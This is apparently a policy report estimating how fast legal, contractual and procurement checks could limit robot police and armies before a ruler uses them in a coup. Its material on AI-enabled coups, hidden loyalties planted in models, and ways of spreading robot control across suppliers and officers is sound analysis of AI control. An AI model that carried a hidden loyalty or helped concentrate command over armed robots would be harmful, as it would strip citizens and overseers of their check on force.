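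The text calls for a responsible human chain of command, and for limits on the kind of target, the area and the length of an operation. Human control helps preserve the old check only if the humans might refuse. The text doesn't specify who they are or how many there must be, so one loyal operator supervising 50 armed robots could satisfy it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a protocol to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would matter much more for policing, but the experts could not agree on it.

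A treaty that bans owning a weapon keeps it from police as well as soldiers. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty, for example, may never use, make, store or sell anti-personnel mines. A ban on owning armed autonomous robots would work the same way, while a rule about how soldiers may use them in battle would let governments keep them available for use at home. Ownership bans are harder to agree, though, especially for robots, because a warehouse robot that carries boxes may need only a weapon and new software to become an armed one.

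A treaty could still help indirectly by slowing military purchases of armed robots. A ruler would then have fewer to turn on the public, and might take longer to assemble a core force of a few thousand.

### The human-rights route

Part of this check already exists in human-rights law, which applies to police in peacetime. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects the right to life and the right to assemble peacefully. The UN's Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, publishes its interpretation of the covenant in general comments. In 2018 it wrote that countries should not put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or in peace, unless they have established that using them would respect the right to life. In 2020 it went further, writing that police at assemblies must never use fully autonomous weapons that can kill people without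 meaningful human intervention.

The committee wrote the 2020 comment in less than two years. Every multilateral treaty in the table took longer than that to come into force. The committee could write another comment, on unarmed robots, remote operators or mass surveillance by machine, in about the same time. The new comment would need no ratification, because the covenant is already binding.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is hard to enforce. The Human Rights Committee's general comments are authoritative opinions, but the committee can't order a government to obey them. Individuals can complain to the committee only if their country has accepted a separate protocol, which the United States has not. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The covenant is therefore weak in the two countries most likely to have large robot forces.

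A new human-rights treaty on robotic policing could be more specific, and its rules for entering into force would probably be easier to meet. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo, 2014) examined 74 treaties and found that only one of the 21 on human rights required ratification by particular kinds of country. A condition like that has held up the Comprehensive Test Ban. But low thresholds have not made human-rights treaties fast. The General Assembly asked for a convention against torture in December 1977 and adopted it in December 1984. The convention entered into force in June 1987, nine and a half years after the request.

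International inspection took much longer to set up. In 1980, Costa Rica proposed a system of visits to prisons and police cells. Governments adopted it in 2002 as an addition to the torture convention, it entered into force in 2006, and the inspectors made their first visit in 2007, 27 years after the proposal. Sending international inspectors into police robot depots could be similarly slow, because governments are less willing to let foreigners watch how they treat their own citizens than how they dispose of old weapons.

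Regional agreements can be quicker. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated a convention on AI and human rights in about two years and opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention covers public authorities, including the police, but not national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect human rights. A ruler facing mass protests would very likely claim this exemption by calling the protests a threat to national security.

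The Council's court, the European Court of Human Rights, can issue binding judgments against a member state, but it is slow. British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar in March 1988, and the court did not rule that the operation had violated their right to life until September 1995. The court can order urgent interim measures within days, but only after someone brings a case, and the robots may already be in use by then.

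The UN Human Rights Council, where Heyns first warned of the danger in 2013, passed its first resolution devoted to AI in October 2026, according to Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026). The Council's resolutions do not bind governments, and it can adopt them by majority vote. If it asked for a treaty on police robots next year and governments moved as quickly as they did on the torture treaty, the new treaty would enter into force in about 2037.

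## Timing measures that need no new institution

Presidents, city councils, judges and companies could use their existing powers to place some limits on robotic police and soldiers within days or months, without a treaty, a dedicated statute or a new agency. These limits can also disappear quickly, so how long they last matters as much as how long they take to adopt.

### Rules on what governments may buy

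American police get some equipment from military surplus and buy more with federal grants, so a president can restrict both by executive order. In January 2015, five months after heavily armed police confronted protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, Barack Obama ordered a review of these programmes. By May the government had a list of equipment it would no longer supply, including any armed vehicle or aircraft. Donald Trump revoked the order in August 2017.

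Joe Biden restored similar limits in May 2022. His order named armed drones and autonomous weapons, and gave agencies 60 days to decide whether they could legally stop supplying them to the police. It may be the closest the United States has come to a national limit on robotic police, and it didn't need a vote. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Biden's order and the earlier one each lasted a little over two and a half years, and neither could stop a city from buying an armed robot with its own money.

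Local purchasing decisions can be just as temporary. New York's police gave up their robotic dog in 2021 after a public outcry, but bought two in 2023 under a new mayor.

Purchasing rules can also remove limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add terms allowing "any lawful use" to every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days.

### Riders on yearly laws

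A rider is a provision that legislators attach to a larger bill that has to pass, such as the defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Committees usually start writing that bill in the spring and the president usually signs it in December, so a rider takes about seven or eight months. A rider that missed this December's law would probably have to wait until December 2027.

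A president who dislikes a rider has to reject the whole bill to stop it. In January 2009 Obama ordered the closure of the prison at Guantánamo Bay. Two years later he signed a defence bill that barred the Pentagon from spending money to move prisoners to the United States, although he objected to the ban. Congress kept renewing it, and the prison was still open when he left office. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it required the army to rename bases that honoured Confederate officers. Congress overrode him nine days later.

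In 2025 Hegseth got around the base rule without repealing it by giving Fort Bragg its old name back, this time in honour of a Second World War paratrooper also called Bragg. A rider on robots would need tighter wording that also covered machines under remote control.

Riders can also take years to win. In 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct state medical cannabis laws. The House voted for the rider in May and Obama signed it in December, but the House had rejected the idea six times since 2003. This kind of spending ban normally lasts a year, so its supporters have to win it again annually. Other provisions in a defence law can be permanent.

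### Orders from a defence minister

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal order, Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, at least seven months after officials first discussed the update publicly. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

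The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or apply to the police, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The department can also rewrite it on its own, though since December 2023 the law has required the secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of a change.

### San Francisco's two votes

City rules can change within a week. A 2021 California law on police military equipment required San Francisco's police to get the elected supervisors' approval for a policy on their equipment, which included 17 remote-controlled robots. The police had no armed robots, but wanted to be able to send one with an explosive charge against a violent suspect, as Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a gunman.

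A supervisor had amended the draft to forbid robots from using force against anyone. The police replaced the ban with a sentence allowing robots to use deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good. On 29 November 2022 the supervisors approved the police version by eight votes to three, after adding that only a few senior officers could authorise such force.

San Francisco ordinances need two votes at separate meetings, and the second is usually a formality. This time the story drew news coverage around the world, and protesters gathered at City Hall on 5 December. The next day the supervisors voted eight to three to forbid robots from using deadly force and sent the question back to a committee.

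The reversal took seven days because the police already had to ask for permission in public, and a required second vote gave opponents a week to object. The state law that made the police ask had taken 15 months to get from proposal to first use. In a city without these two requirements, the police could have written the rule themselves.

The ban binds only the city's own police, and a later board can lift it by the same procedure. San Francisco's voters have already loosened some of the city's other limits. In March 2024 they let the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before the supervisors approve a policy for it.

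### Court orders

Judges can act faster than legislatures. In June 2025 California sued over Trump's use of the National Guard in Los Angeles, and three days later a judge ordered the president to return the troops to the governor's control. An appeals court suspended the order within hours. In October Illinois sued over a deployment there, and another judge blocked it three days later. In December the Supreme Court refused to lift that order.

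These cases show that a court can respond within days to the government's use of force inside the country, but the outcome depends on which judges hear the appeal. A court also needs an existing law to apply and someone with the right to sue. If no law limits police robots, a judge may have little to enforce.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Terms of use let companies limit what customers do with their products. The most serious test of this so far is a dispute over Anthropic's Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute.

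Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

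The two sides exchanged drafts for three months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use an emergency production law to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Some agencies cut off access the same day.

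Hegseth used two different laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts, which have disagreed.

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.
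- In Washington, an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

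Anthropic's limits took no time to build because they were in the terms from the start, but they were only a promise by the customer. Lin found that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argued that some limits would be hard to remove because a government can't alter a supplier's terms by itself. That was true here, but the Pentagon could still change supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. OpenAI said its agreement had safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Lin's ruling still leaves the Pentagon free to choose another company. Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the switch, a rough measure of how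 long one company's refusal can delay a determined buyer. If every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, the buyer couldn't avoid it by switching.

Promises made outside a contract are even weaker. Google promised in June 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, about three months after news of its work on a military drone project set off staff protests. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, but nothing obliges them to keep that promise.

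### Published rules for AI models

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI first published its rules in May 2024, and Anthropic published its current ones in January 2026. A company can write a new rule in days, but the rule has no effect until the company trains a model on it. Lin found that Anthropic can't update a Claude model the way engineers update ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A new rule would probably take several months to reach the military, although that is an estimate.

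The same delay makes the rule harder to remove. A government whose model refuses unlawful orders has to replace or retrain the model before it can remove that rule, whereas it can ignore a contract limit at any time.

However, the rules may not cover the models that matter most. Anthropic wrote them for models on general release, while the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a separate series with fewer safeguards that only the government can use. Outsiders can therefore learn little about Claude Gov from the published rules.

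### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its blacklisting.

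The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision. They must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, 93 days after signing. They also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By comparison, outside audits under Illinois's new law don't begin until 2028.

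The accord is quick because it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. For now, a company that misses a deadline risks little more than embarrassment.

The accord also deals with how companies supervise themselves, so it does not limit what a government may do with robots. But once a company has outside auditors, the government or the company's board could ask them to look for hidden loyalties in models that will control robots. Companies might resist giving the auditors the access they need.

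### Three safeguards for military AI

Forethought recommends three rules for military AI that governments could adopt through purchasing and command regulations. Nobody has applied any of them to a robot force, so the times below are estimates based on the closest precedents.

The first rule requires the AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. Officials would write the rules, put them in the contract, have the supplier train the AI to follow them, and then have independent teams look for situations where it misbehaves. Drafting might take three months. The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated for three months without settling two clauses, and Britain's AI Security Institute took ten months to start testing models.

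3 + 3 + 10 = 16 months

If the testers prepared while the lawyers were still drafting, it might take about ten.

The hardest part of making AI follow the law is deciding who interprets the law when it is unclear. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules meant, they gain hidden power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing as many awkward cases as possible, and more tentatively suggests a simpler rule that autonomous weapons never fire on their own country's citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down an uprising, which would preserve the old check that soldiers can refuse to fire. A ruler could still claim that the protesters were foreign agents, and the rule would not cover unarmed robots.

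A government also has to want an AI that can refuse orders. The appeals court's majority in the Anthropic case worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. A robot that can refuse orders would raise the same concern.

Forethought's next rule is to buy from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could secretly control enough robots for a coup. If an army bought 12,000 armed robots in equal shares from three suppliers, each would have made 4,000, about the number of durable robots needed to replace five battalions. With four suppliers, each would have made 3,000. The suppliers must also use AI from different developers, because a hidden loyalty in a shared model would affect all the robots.

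Splitting an order among companies that already work for the military might take a few months. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies within about a month. A newcomer would take much longer. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months, so a country with only one cleared supplier should allow about two years to split an order.

Buying robots from several suppliers protects against a disloyal manufacturer, but not against a president who commands all the robots. It can even help such a president, since the Pentagon could replace Anthropic so easily only by having other suppliers. To prevent this, every supplier's contract would have to contain the same limits.

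The last rule prevents any one person, including the president, from directing enough machines for a coup. Either many officers each command a small group of robots, or large groups move only after several people approve, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Writing this into military regulations might take about seven months, as the last revision of Directive 3000.09 did. Building the approvals into the control software and practising with them might take another six months, so a year or slightly more in total seems reasonable.

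A limit on how many robots one officer controls gives more protection when the limit is lower. If each officer controls 200 robots, a ruler who needs 4,000 has to win over 20 officers. If each controls 20, the ruler needs 200 officers. Both numbers are far smaller than the 3,000 soldiers the robots replace, and the ruler may be able to choose the officers. The limit would also have to apply at the top of the chain of command. American nuclear forces require two officers to launch a missile together, but the president alone can give the order.

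### Which quick measures last

The main objection to these measures is that a ruler who wants robotic police will cancel them. People and companies have cancelled such limits when they could act alone, but the limits have been harder to remove when somebody else had to agree.

| Measure | Who can undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on police equipment | The president | Trump revoked two, each within three years |
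| Company promise | The company | Google dropped its promise on weapons after 6 years 8 months |
| Limit in a contract | Both sides must agree to change it, but the buyer can leave | The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude |
| City policy on police robots | A majority of the elected council, in public | San Francisco reversed its first vote in seven days |
| Yearly spending ban | Congress, by not renewing it | The Guantánamo ban outlasted Obama's presidency |
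| Permanent rule in a defence law | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Hegseth kept to the wording of the rule on base names and defeated its purpose |
| Court order | A higher court | One order on the National Guard lasted hours, while another survived the Supreme Court |

These are well-known cases, so they can't show how often each kind of measure survives. They do suggest that survival depends mainly on whose consent a repeal needs. A president can cancel an order to police departments in a day, but he needs Congress to end a spending ban before it expires. The consent has to come from somebody the ruler doesn't control, so a city council dominated by the mayor's allies, or a supplier that depends on military contracts, offers little protection.

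Forethought gives another reason to adopt measures that a ruler could remove. Many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and a rule can prevent that opportunity. This seems plausible for a leader who inherits a robot force, but less so for one who has been planning to build it.

Removing a rule can also warn people if they find out in time. The Pentagon doesn't have to report changes to its directive until after it makes them. A rider could require 60 days' notice before any change that gave robots more freedom to use force or put more of them under one person's command. Judges have blocked government actions within three to 17 days of a lawsuit, so opponents would have time to go to court before the change took effect, if a law gave them grounds to sue.

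## Comparing the times: a worked example

A check is in time if D ≤ H + L, meaning that its building time fits inside the head start and the enforcement lag together. Because most proposals fail, the chance of that has two parts:

chance of being ready in time = chance of ever being adopted × share of adopted cases built within H + L

### The American amendment, step by step

An amendment first has to get through Congress. By the count of the U.S. Senate, members proposed 1,554 amendments from 1991 to the end of 2024, and none won two-thirds of both houses. Many were duplicates, so suppose, as a guess, that they came from 50 separate campaigns. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for something that has failed every time so far, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

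1 ÷ (50 + 2) ≈ 2%

The states have ratified 18 of the 24 amendments Congress sent them, counting the Bill of Rights once, or 75%. The chance of adoption is therefore

2% × 75% = 1.5%

Some scholars would put the odds lower. The Amendments Project's *Rewriting the Constitution* says the document has been effectively un-amendable since the 1970s, mainly because of polarisation. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* adds that the states' role creates veto points that would be hard to get past even in good conditions. But a crisis could raise the odds.

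After the events that prompted the 22nd and 25th Amendments, Congress took about four and a half months and 19 months, respectively, to approve them, or roughly a year on average. A year is a generous estimate, because most campaigns have no such shock behind them. A House member first proposed the direct election of senators in 1826, and nearly 300 similar resolutions followed in the House before Congress approved one in 1912, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Suppose also that the amendment is a plain ban, which courts could apply as soon as the states ratify it.

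With a lag of three years and no head start, the states would have two years left. By Huckabee's dates, 13 of the 18 successful ratifications took less than that, or 72%:

1.5% × 72% ≈ 1.1%

With a one-year lag, the chance is zero because Congress takes the whole year. With a ten-year lag, the share rises to 94% and the chance to 1.4%.

The 72% has to be based on only the 18 amendments that the states ratified. Using all 24 would count the six failures twice, since they already lowered the chance of adoption from 2% to 1.5%.

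### Seven checks compared

The same method works for other checks, but the evidence is thinner. The next table gives the inputs. The deadlines of 1, 3 and 10 years are the three lags with no head start, and a three-year head start extends them to 4, 6 and 13 years.

| Check | Chance of adoption | Built within 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 13 years | Basis for the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
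| US amendment | 1.5% | 0% | 72% | 83% | 94% | 94% | 94% | Data on 18 amendments, plus a year for Congress |
| Federal law that needs agency rules | 10% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 94% | 94% | Data on 16 rules from four agencies, plus a year for Congress |
| Narrow limit on one use of a technology | 20% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Data on four limits |
| New oversight body | 10% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Data on five bodies |
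| Arms-control treaty | 5% | 14% | 29% | 43% | 71% | 86% | 86% | Data on seven treaties |
| Rider on the yearly defence bill | 25% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% | Judgement |
| Federal purchasing rule | 40% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Judgement |

The four narrow limits are North Dakota's ban on lethal police drones, the EU's ban on nudification apps, California's law on police equipment and the AI Act's limit on live facial recognition. The five oversight bodies are those in the earlier comparison that a legislature created to restrain somebody, which excludes Homeland Security and the British AI institute. The time for each treaty starts when governments begin negotiating a text.

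The chances of adoption are all judgements, and the amendment's depends on the guess of 50 campaigns. Crime and armed forces bills succeed about 3% to 6% of the time, but a serious proposal with well-placed sponsors should do better, so the table uses 10% for a federal law. It uses the same figure for a new agency, which also needs a law. A narrow limit could also pass in a state or a city. The treaty gets only 5% because it would have to bind the countries with the most robots and cover their police. One official can issue a purchasing rule, but a president who wants a robot force would not allow such a rule.

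Multiplying each chance by each share gives the result.

| Check | No head start: lag of 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | Three-year head start: lag of 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US amendment | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Federal law that needs agency rules | 0% | 3% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Narrow limit | 5% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| New oversight body | 2% | 6% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
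| Arms-control treaty | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Rider on the defence bill | 15% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Purchasing rule | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The last two rows are based entirely on judgement. In the other rows, the timing is based on data and the level on judgement, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. For example, a three-year head start makes a new oversight body four times as likely to be ready if the lag is one year, but makes no difference if the lag is ten years. The table covers only readiness, so a purchasing rule scores well even though the next president could cancel it in a day.

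### How far one assumption moves the answer

The amendment's result depends far more on whether Congress will pass it than on how fast. Suppose a massacre by police robots raised the chance of getting through Congress from 2% to 30%. With a three-year lag and no head start, the chance of being ready would become

30% × 75% × 72% ≈ 16%

which is 15 times the original figure. If Congress took three years instead of one, the same entry would fall to zero, but a three-year head start would bring it back to about 1.2%.

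The estimate for a law that needs agency rules is more sensitive to the assumed timing. If we replace GAO's sample with the Cato Institute's 13-month median and still allow a year for Congress, at least half of such laws would meet a three-year deadline, which would double that entry from 2.5% to 5%.

Slower robot production may not add much time, because the available forecasts are closer than they appear. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow at a constant rate between those years, makers will ship about 2.2 million from 2028 to 2030. The low path from Denain and Rivière gives 1.9 million for the same years. A 5% share of either total is about 100,000 robots, enough to cover an ordinary day in the invented country if the robots are durable. The bank doesn't assume a wartime effort, so a three-year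 lag doesn't require one, though it does require robots that can do the job.

### Errors that make a check look ready

Averages often leave out the failures. USAFacts describes the usual 617-day average for ratification as covering all 27 ratified amendments, but including the 27th would give

(26 × 617 + 74,003) ÷ 27 ≈ 3,335 days

or about nine years, and neither figure counts the amendments that the states never ratified. To catch this error, find out how many proposals the average started with and what happened to the rest.

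A fair comparison uses the middle case for both times, or the whole range for both. It is also a mistake to compare the fastest precedent with a typical lag. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took three months, well within a three-year lag, but the median treaty took more than four and a half years. Comparing the Chemical Weapons Convention's 17 years with a one-year lag has the opposite effect and makes every treaty look too slow.

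Press coverage of an agreement tends to end once it is signed. Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty 30 years ago, but it has still not entered into force. A check described as "passed", "signed" or "adopted" may therefore never have been used, unless the report also gives a date of first use.

People also count only the time after AGI, as in "we would have three years after AGI to pass a law". This leaves out the time available before AGI, and the mistake is recognizable because the calculation has no start date for the work. With a one-year lag, waiting for AGI cuts a new oversight body's chance of being ready in time from 8% to 2% if AGI is three years away. If AGI arrives in 2027, starting now gains at most about a year.

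Finally, plans often assume that everyone will recognise when AGI arrives. A company could use AGI internally for months before anyone outside saw it, and outsiders might then disagree about whether it was AGI. If a legislature took 18 months to agree that AGI had arrived, a three-year lag would leave it 18 months to act. A plan has this flaw if it begins "once AGI arrives" without saying how that arrival will be measured or who will measure it.

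### Preparing drafts and staff in advance

Reformers can do some of the work during the head start, and drafting is the easiest part to do early. The European Commission published its AI bill 14 months after its policy paper on AI. A legislature with a finished text could introduce it the day after a crisis.

In 2020, the British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March and it became law six days later, on 25 March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Coronavirus Act 2020*. Officials had been preparing a draft bill for a flu pandemic since a government exercise in 2016. The Act gave ministers emergency powers, so it shows how quickly a prepared bill can pass when the government wants it. Preparing a bill that limits the government would also save drafting time, but the bill would still have to win the votes.

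Governments can also hire staff before an agency has powers. Britain created Ofcom, its communications regulator, with a short law in March 2002 that let it do little except prepare. A second law set out its powers in July 2003, and Ofcom took over from five older regulators that December. The body that inspects chemical weapons prepared in a similar way while governments were still ratifying its treaty.

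Legislators call a law like the 2002 one a paving bill. It is probably easier to pass than the full law because it restrains nobody yet. A paving bill for a robot inspectorate could pay for testers, security clearances and a laboratory while legislators debate the inspectorate's powers. If the full law then failed, the country would have spent some money on an office with nothing to enforce, but it would also have trained inspectors.

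### Laws that wait for a trigger

A trigger law takes effect when a specified event happens after it passes. The best-known American examples are abortion bans. The Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling stopped states from enforcing such bans until June 2022, but 13 states had passed them anyway, to take effect if the Court overturned *Roe*. According to the Guttmacher Institute, which studies abortion policy, South Dakota's ban dated from 2005, four were at least 15 years old by 2022, and the median dated from 2019.

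Three of the bans were to take effect at once and three after 30 days. The other seven needed an official or a legislative body to certify that the conditions had been met. The 19th (2022) counts ten such bans, apparently including the three with a 30-day delay. Mississippi's ban took effect on 7 July, 13 days after the ruling. According to Axios' *The abortion trigger laws that have gone into effect*, courts temporarily blocked the laws in Louisiana, Utah and Kentucky, so courts can still delay a trigger law at the last stage.

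South Dakota's law was passed 17 years before the Court's ruling triggered it, and took effect immediately after the ruling. Under the test, nearly all its building time fell within the head start. But the trigger was unusually clear, because nobody could dispute that the Court had published its ruling, or when.

Laws triggered by a measurable quantity are a closer model for robotic enforcement, because no court will announce its arrival. Nine states have laws that end their expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, if the federal government cuts the share of the cost it pays, according to LSE (2022). That share is a published percentage, so there is little room to dispute whether it has been cut.

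### How governments evade triggers

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 contains the most relevant trigger in American law. A president who reports sending forces into "hostilities" must withdraw them within 60 days of the report unless Congress approves, so the limit applies even if Congress never votes. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* describes how presidents of both parties have got around it.

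One way is to divide a conflict into pieces. In 1987 and 1988 the Reagan administration treated its clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf as separate incidents, so each new report restarted the clock, and the fighting lasted at least ten months. Another is to declare the hostilities over. On 1 May 2026 Trump told Congress that the war with Iran had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April. American forces were still blockading Iranian ports, and a US destroyer had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April.

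The evasion most troubling for a law on robots came in the autumn of 2025. The Trump administration had reported its first strike on a suspected drug boat to Congress, and the 60-day period ended on 3 November. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* reports that the administration then argued that the strikes were not hostilities, since drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews could not endanger American personnel. Euronews (2025) attributes this position to Elliot Gaiser, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Obama's lawyers had made a partly similar argument about air strikes on Libya in 2011. On this reasoning, the law limits a government less as it replaces soldiers with machines.

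These arguments were possible because Congress never defined "hostilities" in the law itself. A House committee had explained, but only in a report, that the word covered confrontations in which nobody had yet fired a shot. Two years later the State Department adopted a much narrower meaning, an active exchange of fire. A trigger for robotic enforcement would need to have its terms defined in the law.

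| Possible trigger | How a ruler could evade it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies hold more than 500 robots able to restrain or shoot people | Divide them among the police, the army and private contractors, or buy unarmed robots and arm them later | Count all owners together, include leased robots, and count any machine that can carry a weapon |
| One operator supervises more than ten such robots | Add staff who approve everything the machines propose | Require every operator to have a working stop control, and let inspectors see how often they use it |
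| An independent laboratory shows that a robot can arrest a person unaided | Keep the best robots secret | Let tests on similar commercial robots count |
| A fixed date, such as 1 January 2029 | Persuade the legislature to postpone it | Require a two-thirds vote to postpone, where the constitution allows that |

The numbers in the table are only illustrations, but a threshold based on robots in service leaves little time however it is worded. Suppose a ruler needs 4,000 durable robots for a core force and the factory delivers 1,000 a month. A trigger at 1,000 robots leaves three months before the force is complete, and lowering it to 100 leaves only 3.9 months. Such a trigger therefore works only with a limit that a court can apply at once. A limit that needs a new agency would have to start when the government signs the contract, or on a fixed date.

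Someone also has to decide that the threshold has been reached. The state officials who certified the abortion bans mostly wanted them, but an attorney general who serves the president would have strong reason to delay certifying that the president had enough robots to reach the threshold.

Congress faced this problem in 1985, when it passed automatic spending cuts that would start if the budget deficit exceeded a target. It gave the head of GAO the job of deciding how much to cut. The Supreme Court struck that part down in July 1986, in the ruling that officers whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. Congress then gave the job to the president's budget office. Politicians met some of the targets with accounting tricks, such as moving a military payday into a different financial year, and Congress abandoned fixed targets in 1990.

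A better design for robots would reverse the default by applying the limit unless the government proved to a court that it was below the threshold. Any state could challenge the count. Delay and secrecy would then work against the government. A later majority could still repeal the law before the trigger was met, so the law would protect best where the same parties are likely to stay strong enough to block repeal.

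### Whether AI will speed up lawmaking too

If AI can speed up factories, it may also speed up legislatures, and there is some evidence that it already does. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that a British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and spot attempts to stall a bill. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI that writes first drafts of the notes explaining each clause.

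AI can also find loopholes, which would matter for a law that a government wants to evade. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a mistake in a gambling law. The mistake was costing the state about €2 million a month in tax. The British government told Parliament in May that its officials mostly use AI to check and criticise drafts, with a human drafter responsible for the text (Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026)).

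The American experience has been worse. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text, now often spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them. Typical faults include misquoted laws and bad definitions, according to NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*. The office prepared 30,494 bills for the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced. Gizmodo reports that requests in 2025 were 72% higher than two years earlier. The office had 78 attorneys, most with less than ten years' experience there.

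These complaints will probably fade as the models improve and staff learn to use them. The number of drafts may not fall, though, because anyone can now produce a plausible bill in minutes. People can produce objections just as quickly, so opponents of a limit on robots could overwhelm an agency with comments that it has to read. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that governments could stop people from flooding consultations by letting each citizen respond only once.

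Researchers who examined about 4,200 proposals in the British Parliament found growing use of AI and no disclosures of it, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026). In the United States, no regulation requires a human to draft a law, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. Skipping steps to save time can cause delays later. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to help write rules, and Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warned that a judge could strike down a rule if officials skipped required steps.

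Drafting and analysis are only part of the building time, which limits how much AI can save. Suppose they take up half of the four years an average rule needs, while public comments, reviews and political decisions take the other half. If AI did the drafting and analysis ten times faster, the rule would take

2 ÷ 10 + 2 = 2.2 years

Adding a year for Congress gives 3.2 years instead of five. That would still miss a three-year lag with no head start.

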